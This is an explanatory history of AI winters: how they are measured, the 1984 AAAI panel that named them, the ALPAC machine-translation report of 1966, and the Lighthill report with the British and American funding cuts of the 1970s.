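# AI winters: past slumps in AI funding and progress, and what could bring another

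## What an AI winter is and how one is measured

An AI winter is a lasting fall in funding for and interest in artificial intelligence after a period of high expectations. Technical progress sometimes stalls at the same time. Most histories count two such winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s, and the term dates from the boom between them.

### The 1984 panel

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's principal society, held its annual meeting in Austin, Texas. *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson, 1984) describes an exhibition hall where young companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp demonstrated some of the field's first commercial products. Both sold tools for building expert systems, which are programs that apply several hundred or more if-then rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task.

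The same meeting held a panel on whether all this would end badly. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, published the transcript in the society's magazine the following year. Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing a "deep unease" among researchers who had been around for more than about four years. He then sketched a worst case, set five years ahead:

- The Strategic Computing Initiative, an American military program that was meant to produce self-driving vehicles among other things, collapses when the vehicles fail to work.
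- The Fifth Generation project, Japan's national effort to build a new kind of computer for AI, goes nowhere, and the Japanese government gets out of computing.
- Every startup fails.
- Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and the other large companies lose interest.
- A backlash follows in which nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

McDermott said some people already called this condition the "AI Winter", after nuclear winter. Scientists were then debating whether a nuclear war would throw up enough soot to cool the whole planet, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. McDermott thought the worst case was unlikely, and a milder version unlikely too, but in Haigh's judgment, it was happening much as McDermott had described by the end of the decade.

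The transcript shows that Drew McDermott described the scenario and used the term, which he had picked up from others. Later accounts misattribute the warning. An archived encyclopedia article, *AI winter*, credits it to Roger Schank, also of Yale, and Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. Other versions name Schank and John McDermott, a Carnegie Mellon researcher who was much less worried than Drew McDermott. Minsky was not on the panel; his name comes up because another speaker, the *Science* journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop, had sat on a different panel with him that week.

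The encyclopedia article also describes a winter as a chain reaction in which researchers turn pessimistic, then the press does, then funders cut, and serious research ends. That fits poorly with Schank's account, in which the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant" and the chain ran through big business. Large companies were setting up AI groups and often staffing them with people who had read one book on the subject. Those groups would deliver less than their employers hoped. The companies' presidents would then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and the government would lose its enthusiasm too.

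John McDermott doubted that disappointment leads to cuts at all. He considered four mistaken beliefs customers might hold, about what AI systems can do, how much training it takes to build one, how often projects succeed and how rarely the finished product makes a mistake. In each case he expected customers to end up better informed and still willing to pay, as long as a fair share of the systems proved useful. An audience member objected that the companies sending staff to one-day tutorials were the ones with the big money, and that they did have high hopes. The panel did not settle the disagreement.

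The other two forecasts were milder than Drew McDermott's. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, predicted a shakeout among the companies selling AI machines and expert systems, while government funding held steady or grew. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble shrinks without bursting and researchers return to research. One part of McDermott's worst case had already begun. An audience member from a very large company said its four-person AI group had started saying "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems" and was trying to drop the term "AI".

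### The conventional dates

The usual chronology dates the first winter to 1974–1980 and the second to 1987–1993, though some accounts extend the second to 2000. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) dates them more loosely, from the mid-1970s through 1980 and from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s.

The first AI winter is disputed. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh argues that the research community kept growing throughout the 1970s. He accepts the second winter but puts its length at two decades, longer than any other estimate. Its end date depends on what one counts.

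### Money, reputation and progress

People use the word "winter" for slumps in AI's funding, reputation or technical progress. Funding includes grants, company budgets and venture capital. Reputation is harder to measure, but a fair test is whether putting "AI" on a proposal helps or hurts it. Technical progress means that programs get better at doing things.

Senator describes a winter as a time when research funding dries up, people avoid the term AI in proposals, companies end their investments and pilot projects, and articles appear about why the technology failed. These signs all concern money or reputation, so a field could show every one of them while its programs kept improving.

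An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that a country pays several laboratories to build programs that grade timber from photographs.

| Year | Funding | Reputation | Boards graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | High | 70% |
| 4 | $30 million | Poor | 82% |
| 7 | $100 million | High | 90% |
| 10 | $200 million | High | 91% |

Suppose a ministry funds research on automated timber grading. Between years 1 and 4 it loses patience and cuts the budget by 70%, and people at conferences start to mock the field. Over the same period, cameras and computers get cheaper, and the surviving laboratories raise accuracy by twelve percentage points. This period counts as a winter because funding and reputation fell, even though the technology improved. Between years 7 and 10 the budget doubles and the press is admiring, but accuracy hardly changes.

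Years 7 to 10 are a *plateau*, a period when capability hardly improves although people keep investing money, computing power and effort. A *pause* can look the same on a chart, but in a pause someone holds back training, release or spending, and progress resumes when the restraint is lifted. If a sawmill accident in year 8 had led the government to forbid new training runs until year 10, accuracy would also have stayed flat, and a reader could not tell from the last column alone which had happened.

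*Diminishing returns* means that each further unit of input produces a smaller improvement than the last. If the first $100 million raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the second to 85% and the third to 87%, returns are diminishing even though accuracy is still improving. A sponsor who raises the budget fast enough may not notice for years. One way diminishing returns can lead to a winter is for the sponsor to decide that the next percentage point costs too much and stop paying.

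A boom can also end without a winter. Senator attributes winters to disillusionment and describes two other outcomes. In "realism", expectations deflate slowly until people know what the technology is good for. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. Chandrasekaran's dusk is close to realism.

### Symbolic AI, neural networks and language models

The programs that people call AI have changed completely since 1984, and this matters for any attempt to measure the field by its name.

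*Symbolic AI*, the dominant approach until the 1990s, consists of programs that manipulate symbols using hand-written rules of logic. A symbolic timber grader might contain the rule "if a knot is wider than three centimeters and touches the edge, reject the board". Expert systems are a type of symbolic AI. Anyone can read the rules, but someone has to write and update each one.

A *neural network* is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns the strengths of the connections, called weights, from examples. To train one to grade boards, its builders show it thousands of photographs of boards labeled with the correct grades. When it gets one wrong, a procedure adjusts the weights to make the right answer a little more likely next time. The builders don't write a rule about knots, and the rule the network learns is hard to find in its weights.

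A *large language model* (LLM) is a very large neural network trained to predict text. During training, it predicts what comes next in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts its weights according to what did come next. This is repeated across an enormous quantity of writing. Today's chatbots are built on LLMs, as are AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks with many steps. Senator treats LLMs as another way of capturing knowledge. Specialists dictated the knowledge in an expert system rule by rule, whereas an LLM acquires its knowledge from the vast, unchecked text of the internet.

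Until recently, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, people were more likely to promote neural networks as machine learning, deep learning or big data than as AI. This was partly because the winter had given the term "artificial intelligence" a bad name, and partly because believers in symbolic AI ran the AI societies.

### The yardsticks and what they miss

AI Index (2018), an annual collection of statistics on the field, sorts its data into "volume of activity", which includes student numbers and venture capital, and "technical performance", which includes how well computers answer questions and how quickly they can be trained to detect objects. Most of the figures historians have for past winters measure volume of activity, so they reflect money and reputation, and progress only indirectly.

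**Agency budgets** are the most direct measure of AI funding, at least for the decades when governments paid for nearly all of it. They miss work that researchers continue under another label, as Drew McDermott expected them to do. They also give a few institutions a lot of weight. As Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM, the elite laboratories that depended on big military contracts also trained the people who later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs, so those laboratories' bad years may be mistaken for a slump across the whole field. Today agency budgets would miss most of the money. Senator, citing Stanford's figures, puts corporate investment in AI in 2024 at more than $252 billion.

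**Society membership** shows how many people care enough about AI to pay a fee. Haigh uses membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group in his case about the 1970s. But a member may have no grant or job in the field, and membership can rise just because computing as a whole is growing, so he compares the group with the association as a whole.

**Conference attendance** shows the second winter more clearly. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986 and reached bottom around 1999. It recovered fully only in the early 2010s. By then the community had spread from two general meetings to about a dozen specialized ones, so a count of only the original two would have missed much of the recovery. The AAAI also skipped its conference in 1981 and 1985 because the international one was in North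 America, which complicates comparisons between years. For recent years, Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* warns that virtual and hybrid formats make the totals hard to interpret.

**Publication counts** track research effort, but they lag behind funding because papers take time to write. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by more than 300% between 1998 and 2018, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index Report 2019*. That figure doesn't show how much of the growth came before the boom of the 2010s, and it counts all papers equally, regardless of their importance.

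Counting words in paper titles is quicker but less reliable. Senator found 23 papers describing applications at the 1982 AAAI conference, during the heyday of expert systems, but only four had the word "expert" in the title. Title counts do show what is in fashion, however. The number of titles mentioning large language models rose from one in 2022 to two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

**Word counts in books** come from Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a phrase appears in a large body of English text. In Haigh's chart in Communications of the ACM, use of "artificial intelligence" peaks in the 1980s and falls steeply in the 1990s. By 2010 the phrase appears less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use is still falling. By this measure the second winter lasted into the 2010s, more than a decade past the low point in attendance. But the count doesn't distinguish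 praise from mockery, and it misses work that goes by another name, such as a book about neural networks that says only "machine learning".

**Prizes** are an even slower measure. No one in AI won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, from 1995 to 2010. Haigh counts this as part of the winter, but grants that major awards trail the research by years. The 2018 award went to Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, some of which they did during that period.

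Nearly all of these series are also American, British or at least English-language. Haigh cautions that the slump may not match what happened elsewhere. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

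## Machine translation after the ALPAC report of 1966

The earliest slump in most histories of AI hit a single application, translating Russian into English by computer. American defense and intelligence agencies funded the research for about a decade. Most of the funding ended after a committee of scientists compared the results with the work of human translators.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

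On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that turned Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed the sentences in Latin letters, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The story made the front page of the New York Times. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a small system, with a dictionary of 250 items (word stems and endings), six rules, and a little over 60 sentences that the team had chosen in advance.

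One of the rules dealt with ambiguous words. The Russian stem "ugl-" can mean "angle" or "coal", and the dictionary stored both. A code on the stem made the machine check the ending, where another code selected "angle" for "-a" or "coal" for "-ya". Another rule swapped two words, so that "general major" came out as "major general". The rules used only neighboring items and never chose between more than two English equivalents.

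The sentences fit within these limits and had no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Most were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal." About 20 covered other subjects. The journalists liked those best, but the team had written dictionary entries and codes specially for those sentences.

Newspapers quoted Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, as saying that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years". Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported that he thought translating scientific and technical literature might need as many as 100 rules.

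Dostert also wanted to attract money, and in June 1956 Georgetown received a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), though the funds came from the CIA. Soviet researchers had by then started their own project. More than 20 people joined the Georgetown project, and within months they abandoned the coding scheme used in the demonstration. In Hutchins's judgment, sponsors over the following years were too generous and not questioning enough.

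### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and one of the first people to work full time on machine translation, argued in 1960 that better rules would not be enough. He imagined a story in which a child, Little John, looks for his toy box and finally finds it, followed by the sentence: "The box was in the pen."

"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where a small child plays. Someone translating "The box was in the pen" into French has to choose between "stylo" and "parc". Grammar doesn't help, because both meanings are nouns, and there is no ending to distinguish them, as there was with "ugl-". A program could look for related words nearby, but "The pen was in the box" contains the same words and probably refers to the writing instrument.

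A human reader knows that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, and that things don't fit inside smaller things. None of this is in the text. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless for programmers to supply the machine with such facts, because they would have to give it a whole encyclopedia and couldn't tell in advance which facts the next sentence would require. He concluded that researchers should give up on fully automatic, high-quality translation and settle for human help or a rougher result.

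This is a strong argument against relying on hand-written rules, but it doesn't rule out a machine that acquires the knowledge some other way. Nobody in 1960 knew how to build such a machine. Decades later, neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text learned a good deal of that knowledge.

### What the committee measured

The Department of Defense, the NSF and the CIA paid for most of the research. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964, under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The members who stayed to the end included the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp and the AI researcher Alan Perlis. The other two, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with its progress, according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996).

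ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gives two possible reasons for an agency to fund machine translation research: the work might be intellectually challenging and relevant to the agency's mission, or it might promise early savings or better service. The committee concluded that agencies had mostly funded the research for the second reason, so it studied translation as a service.

The ALPAC report found no shortage of translators. The federal employment office in Washington had about 500 registered and no requests for a full-time one. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government bureau that sent work to specialists who worked at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

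The committee then compared costs. The Air Force ran a machine translation system in Ohio, where editors corrected the output by hand.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words |
|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40.00 |
| Air Force machine translation, corrected by editors | $36.00 |
| Outside contractors | $33.00 |
| JPRS | $21.60 |

The comparison was kind to the machine. Its $36 left out overhead and the cost of the equipment, whereas the JPRS price included overhead.

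Machine translation was also slow. An average document took 109 days, or 44 if urgent, while JPRS promised 50 pages in 15 days. Most of the delay came from editing, production and waiting between the many steps, so a faster computer would have made little difference.

To measure quality, Carroll took three human and three machine translations of the same Russian book. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated sentences from each translation for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. The human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30, and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. A score of 5 meant the reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study".

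The printed samples show why. In an article on space biology, the Air Force system produced "cages of different fabrics in culture" where the Russian meant cells of different tissues. Russian uses one word for both "cell" and "cage", and one for both "tissue" and "fabric". Another system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". These errors are examples of Bar-Hillel's problem in ordinary scientific prose.

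The committee also considered whether *uncorrected* output might be cheap enough to be worth using. It worked out the saving per 1,000 words as follows:

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

Here C_H is the cost of human translation ($21.60), C_M is the cost of raw machine output ($7.63), W is the cost of a reader's time ($10 an hour), and N is the number of readers. T_M and T_H are the hours it takes to read 1,000 words of machine output and of human translation, which the committee put at 0.16 and 0.08. Machine output is therefore $13.97 cheaper to produce, but the extra reading time costs 80 cents per reader. Human translation becomes cheaper overall at 18 readers, and one agency routinely made 175 copies of about nine-tenths of its translations.

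The reading time is the weakest number in this calculation because it came from Carroll's raters, who timed themselves both reading and rating each sentence. In another study that ALPAC cites, readers of raw output were only 21% slower, though they also understood 25% to 29% less. Using 21% in the formula moves the break-even point to between 65 and 85 readers, depending on whether the figure refers to speed or time. The result still favors human translation for anything with 175 readers, but the case for using raw output when there are few readers is stronger than the committee acknowledged.

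Correcting machine output was also not clearly worse than translating from scratch. The committee gave both tasks to 23 translators, who averaged 8.7 words a minute at each. The four fastest translators were about a third slower when correcting, while the four slowest were about a third faster.

### What the committee recommended and what was cut

ALPAC concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. But its first recommendation was to support computational linguistics, the study of language using computers, as a science, whether or not the work helped translators.

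The report's second recommendation was to improve translation in practical ways, including better tests of quality and computer aids for human translators. The committee was impressed by a West German military agency whose computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text. In a small trial, translators without the glossary took 66% longer on average.

Harvey Brooks, whose committee reviewed the report for the Academy, wrote in a letter printed at the front that people feared it would be read as a reason to cut computational linguistics as well. Pierce had therefore written a statement recommending $2.5 to $3 million a year for that field, spread over four or five centers. The report's support for the field was still easy to overlook. Even Hutchins, in his close study of the report, writes that its recommendations failed to support any kind of language processing by computer.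 He lists only the practical proposals, although the recommendation to support computational linguistics comes first on the same page.

The committee said that the government had spent some $20 million over ten years on machine translation and closely related subjects. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation itself received closer to $12–13 million, because the committee's total included other linguistic work and probably a lot of computer equipment. Either ten-year total is small compared with the roughly $13 million a year that the committee estimated the government spent on ordinary translation.

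Historians usually describe the funding cut by how long it lasted. Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, says the report effectively ended most research funding for a decade. *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008), a blog post about the report, mentions a widespread view that it eliminated nearly all American government support for more than two decades.

Sponsors had begun to withdraw from machine translation before the report, which sped up their retreat. Projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Other projects outlasted the report by years. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The report did wider damage to the field's reputation, and Hutchins recalls that for years an interest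 in machine translation was "almost shameful".

American agencies were still willing to buy a translation system, even though they had largely stopped paying for research on new ones. Peter Toma left the Georgetown project in 1962 and founded a company, Computer Concepts, whose experimental system was a forerunner of SYSTRAN, which became one of the best-known translation systems. ALPAC had printed the experimental system's output among the poor samples. In 1970 the Air Force installed SYSTRAN at the same Ohio center whose machine translation the committee had criticized, and the European Commission acquired it in 1976.

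A group at the University of Montreal built Météo, a system that translated weather forecasts from English into French, and it went into daily use in the late 1970s. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, so their words are rarely ambiguous. "Front," for example, almost always means a weather front. The system passed sentences it couldn't analyze to a human translator. Demand was steady because Canada has two official languages and needs every forecast in both.

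### Whether the committee judged too narrowly

Hutchins mainly criticizes the committee for considering only what American scientists and agencies needed, which was mostly English translations of Russian documents, and ignoring commerce, industry and other language pairs. Météo supports this criticism, since it met a need that a survey of Russian science would never have revealed. He also thinks the report reinforced an English-centered outlook that held back American research while work continued in Europe and Japan.

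He also criticizes ALPAC's evidence. The report printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration next to output from four later systems and pointed out that the older sentences read better. But the 1954 team had built its program around those sentences, while the later systems had to translate an article without preparation. The committee did not mention that two of the four later systems were still experimental prototypes.

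Some users disagreed with the committee as well. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had a Georgetown system, 16 to 20 scientists regularly used unedited translations. A laboratory official said the scientists were satisfied, mainly because the translations came quickly, even though they cost no less than human ones. The committee's figures can't rule out such cases, because the formula leaves out the value of getting a translation sooner.

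The main defense of the committee is that it correctly told its sponsors, who were buying a service, that they could get a better one for less. Hutchins himself accepts that the quality was poor and didn't seem to justify the funding, and that the committee was right to recommend basic research and aids for translators. Victor Yngve, who ran the project at MIT, agreed with Pierce that machine translation was useless without editing and probably uneconomical with it. He expected fully automatic translation to become feasible one day, but said nobody knew when.

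On balance, the committee was right about the systems it examined and about the translation of Russian documents in Washington, but it mistakenly treated that work as most of the market. Its brief covered the "general field" of mechanical translation, so it could have looked further.

### Why one report mattered so much

A few agencies provided almost all the funding and had asked for joint advice, so one unfavorable report reached nearly every sponsor at once. Companies were not ready to replace that funding. J. C. R. Licklider of IBM told the committee that he would not advise his company to set up a translation service based on edited machine output. Paul Garvin of the Bunker-Ramo Corporation, who had done the linguistic work for the 1954 demonstration, said the same about his own company.

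Human translation also had a market price, so officials could see that machine translation was more expensive. They had no such comparison for a program that proved theorems. Funding might have continued despite the higher price if researchers could have shown that it would soon fall or that quality would soon improve, but the semantic problem made either hard to promise. Bar-Hillel had described that problem years before the report, and some sponsors had kept funding the work, so the technical obstacle was not enough to end funding by itself.

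The rest of AI was largely unaffected. The Pentagon's research agency continued to fund the laboratories at MIT and Stanford generously, and the mid-1960s are usually remembered as a golden age for the field, as Communications of the ACM notes. The cuts associated with the Lighthill report, a British review of AI research as a whole, came in the 1970s.

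## Government cuts in Britain and the United States in the 1970s

Governments in Britain and the United States became stricter about funding AI in the 1970s. The British research council asked an eminent mathematician to assess the field, and he concluded that the central part of it was failing. In the United States, Congress required military research money to be spent on military purposes, and the Pentagon's research agency began pressing its AI laboratories for usable results. Accounts of a "first AI winter" are based mainly on these two episodes.

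### Why Britain asked James Lighthill

The Science Research Council (SRC) was the main funder of scientific research at British universities. By 1971 it was receiving more and more applications for work in AI, mostly from a few groups. The two largest were at Sussex and Edinburgh. Edinburgh, where Donald Michie had founded the country's oldest AI group, was also pressing the SRC to buy a PDP-10, the American computer most AI researchers in the United States used.

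The SRC's chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote in September 1971 to Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge professor of applied mathematics who was famous for his work on fluids but had no background in AI. Lighthill agreed to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found the bill among Lighthill's papers, which came to £491.40 for 39 days at £12.60 a day.

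Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the SRC published it early the next year. The volume, *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), also contains four replies. It leaves out everything Lighthill had written about particular British groups, so readers had to guess which criticisms he meant for Edinburgh.

Lighthill's independence is open to question. Agar shows that the SRC gave him a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) describes as quite strong. Haigh goes further, writing in Communications of the ACM that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

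Agar argues that throughout his career Lighthill believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He had once held back a major paper, on the noise made by moving air, for 16 months so that he could rewrite it for the engineers who designed aircraft engines. That outlook made him likely to judge research with no clear user harshly, so Flowers may have influenced the result simply by choosing him.

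Lighthill's report is the one people remember, but it was only one of several opinions the SRC received. Another came in 1972 from a panel of computing professionals, who recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence.

### The attack on the middle category

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories according to its purpose:

- **A, advanced automation**, aimed to replace people at specific tasks, such as reading printed characters, translating documents or working out the structure of a chemical.
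- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system**, used programs as models of how brains and minds work.
- **B, the bridge**, was supposed to link the other two. Lighthill said the letter also stood for "building robots", by which he meant devices or programs that mimic human abilities without doing a useful job in a person's place.

A chess program was therefore a "robot", while a real robot that packed parcels belonged under automation.

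Lighthill argued that automation was closer to control engineering, and brain research closer to biology, than either was to the other, and that each could survive without the other. Only the bridge between them made AI a single field, and it was worth funding only if it supplied ideas to the work on either side. Lighthill thought it had supplied very few. He predicted that over the next 25 years the useful parts of AI would merge with neighboring fields, while work on the bridge would lose prestige and then funding.

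Lighthill was not impressed by automation either, and called machine translation its most notorious disappointment, citing the American review of 1966. But he found some successes, including DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. It succeeded because its builders had studied the chemistry in great detail and put what they learned into the program. Throughout the field, he saw that programs worked when people supplied a lot of knowledge about a narrow subject, and that general-purpose programs disappointed.

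Lighthill was most critical of the work on robots. Programs needed large amounts of computer time just to tell everyday objects apart against a plain background. Engineers were struggling to give robots a level of hand-eye coordination that he compared to what an octopus can learn. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like a good amateur at an English county club.

The hardest case for Lighthill was a program by Terry Winograd of MIT, now known as SHRDLU, which held a conversation in English about colored blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out orders to stack the blocks, answered questions about what it had done and queried ambiguous commands. Lighthill admired it and added a postscript about it. But he pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for a slow conversation about a tabletop, and he expected the method to fail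 on larger subjects.

Some of the report reads oddly now, such as Lighthill's heavily qualified speculation that men build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. Other passages responded to equally strange claims from respected scientists, who had written to him that a machine with human-level general intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

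### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, the *combinatorial explosion*. The number of combinations a program may have to consider grows far faster than the size of the problem.

Suppose a program proves theorems by trying facts three at a time. With 10 facts, there are 120 possible sets of three. With 1,000 facts, there are about 166 million. Multiplying the number of facts by 100 multiplies the number of combinations by more than a million.

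Chess shows how quickly looking ahead becomes expensive. Imagine a program that considers every legal move, then every reply to each one, and so on. The possibilities form a tree, with a branch for each move. If every position offers *b* moves and the program looks *d* moves ahead, counting each player's turn separately, the number of positions at the ends of the branches is:

N = b^d

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. The table is based on an imaginary computer that checks a million final positions a second.

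| Moves ahead | Final positions, full search | Time needed | Final positions, best-case pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | About a thousandth of a second | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.84 billion | 31 minutes | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 26 days | 3 million |
| 10 | 2.76 quadrillion | 87 years | 105 million |

A chess computer 1,000 times faster could search fewer than two extra moves ahead in the same time, because each move multiplies the work by 35. This is why Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion would quickly cancel out gains in computing power.

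The last column shows the effect of *alpha-beta pruning*, a method that Michie listed among AI's achievements in his reply. If the program finds an opponent's reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it drops that move without checking the other replies. It still picks a move as good as the one a full search would find. In the best case, searching eight moves ahead takes three seconds instead of 26 days.

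John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, although Lighthill had written as though it had taken them by surprise. Much of their work, McCarthy said, consisted of finding *heuristics*, or ways to reduce it. He conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

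Both men had a point. Pruning makes the tree much smaller, but the tree still grows exponentially. Looking ahead ten moves instead of eight multiplies even the best-case count by 35. Reaching the best case also requires the program to examine the strongest moves first, which takes some knowledge of chess. A program can save more by ignoring moves that look unpromising, but then it may miss the right one. McCarthy said chess programs usually went wrong because they had failed to examine a line of play.

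Chess programs eventually overcame the problem well enough to win. In 1997, 25 years after Lighthill wrote his survey, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Deep Blue could do little besides play chess, so its win does not refute Lighthill's main claim. He was right that it was unrealistic to expect, before the end of the century, general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge.

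### The replies and the televised debate

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote the longest of the four replies in Lighthill and colleagues. He kept the letter B but said it should stand for "basic" research. He thought this work had its own aim, to discover which mechanisms can produce intelligent behavior and what principles they share. He argued that it also trained the people and produced the ideas that the other two categories needed, so underfunding it would damage the work Lighthill wanted to keep.

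Sutherland was much more critical of British AI. He wrote that Britain was doing little first-class basic work and that much of its research was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He thought spending a large sum at once, such as £1 million, would be wasteful because there were too few good researchers to use it. He recommended sending young people to the United States, supporting the best individuals for five to seven years and buying a PDP-10 computer.

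Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly agreed with Lighthill. He thought "artificial intelligence" was a pernicious label for a mixed set of activities, and that it would be as wrong to refuse money to everything under the label as to give it all special treatment. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh accepted most of the criticism of AI as technology but defended its value to psychology, arguing that a theory written as a program has to be precise and that its defects show as soon as someone runs it. He suggested calling the subject "cognitive science".

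Michie attacked how Lighthill had conducted his survey. Lighthill had thanked a long list of people, including McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, but according to Michie he had read the leading Americans' papers without asking for their views. This was a serious omission if, as Michie said, the American effort was at least 20 times as large as the British one. Michie also suggested that Lighthill should have asked to see the robotics work when he visited Edinburgh.

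Michie thought "building robots" was a misleading name for the middle of the field, because researchers built robots to test theories, much as aircraft engineers build wind tunnels. He argued that aerodynamics, not "building wind tunnels", links aircraft design to the study of birds. He admitted that AI's equivalent of aerodynamics was still primitive, but said researchers were trying to develop it.

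Lighthill's three-part scheme may have come from Michie. Agar notes that in a 1960s survey for the SRC, Michie drew computing and brain research as the two ends of a dumbbell, joined by a bridge with a question mark on it. The two pictures are so alike that Agar concludes Lighthill must have taken his from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

McCarthy made the same objection as Sutherland and Michie, and put it most clearly. He considered the field's main scientific activity to be the study of information and problem solving, regardless of the application or whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. Lighthill's categories left this out. McCarthy argued that playing chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. If studying such things is a science in its own right, it doesn't have to be justified by its contributions to automation or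 psychology.

McCarthy also responded to one of Lighthill's favorite examples, an automatic landing system for aircraft that was built with conventional engineering and was safer than human pilots. He said the system relied on radio signals and a runway guaranteed to be clear. Landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows or potholes would need AI, he argued, and so would driving a car in an uncontrolled environment. He considered driving an even harder problem, one that AI techniques were not nearly ready to solve fully.

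He also criticized the field for a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works or what others can learn from it. He wanted people who invented general schemes for intelligence to be more guarded about their hopes, since some had published predictions that failed. Overall, he judged that AI had been "only moderately successful".

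Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London in 1973, for a BBC program called *Controversy*. McCarthy later recalled one exchange in a note kept in the Stanford laboratory's archive, SAILDART (1990). Lighthill argued that if the bridge work were any good, it would have had more applications by then. McCarthy replied that scientists had studied turbulence, a problem in Lighthill's own field, for 100 years without fully understanding it. Lighthill said it was time to give up on turbulence, too. McCarthy was "completely floored", and disappointed when the BBC left the exchange out. He was writing from memory and misdated the debate to 1974, but if he remembered the answer correctly, Lighthill was applying a standard that would also have ended a good deal of worthwhile research in physics. McCarthy noted that other researchers had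 since made considerable advances on turbulence.

The report's main weakness is that Lighthill assumed basic research in AI could have no purpose of its own and judged it by its usefulness to others. His observations about what programs could do were sounder. Even his critics accepted that success had depended on detailed knowledge of narrow subjects, and none of them could show him a general-purpose program that worked well.

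### What happened to British AI research

A historical introduction to the online edition of the report by Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academic leaders and funders, which lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody mounted another major effort until 1982. The introduction is good evidence about AI's reputation but weaker evidence about its funding, because it gives no figures for what the SRC spent on AI before or after the report.

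Edinburgh's troubles had begun earlier. Gregory had already moved to Bristol when Lighthill was gathering opinions, and Longuet-Higgins left later. Lighthill blamed both departures on difficulties inside the university. In a 1982 letter, which Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because the university had reorganized the work and Michie had "moved to the sidelines". Michie accepted early retirement that year.

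Lighthill had an obvious interest in this version of events. In October 1982 Needham, who had sided with him ten years before, wrote a review of British AI with the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer. They recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that Edinburgh was short of both, regardless of the atmosphere there.

Michie's projects may also have been closer to industry than Lighthill acknowledged. Michie had helped launch a company to sell software for POP-2, a programming language his department had developed. By Lighthill's own principles, this should have counted in Edinburgh's favor. Agar asks whether Lighthill was unaware of it or chose to set it aside.

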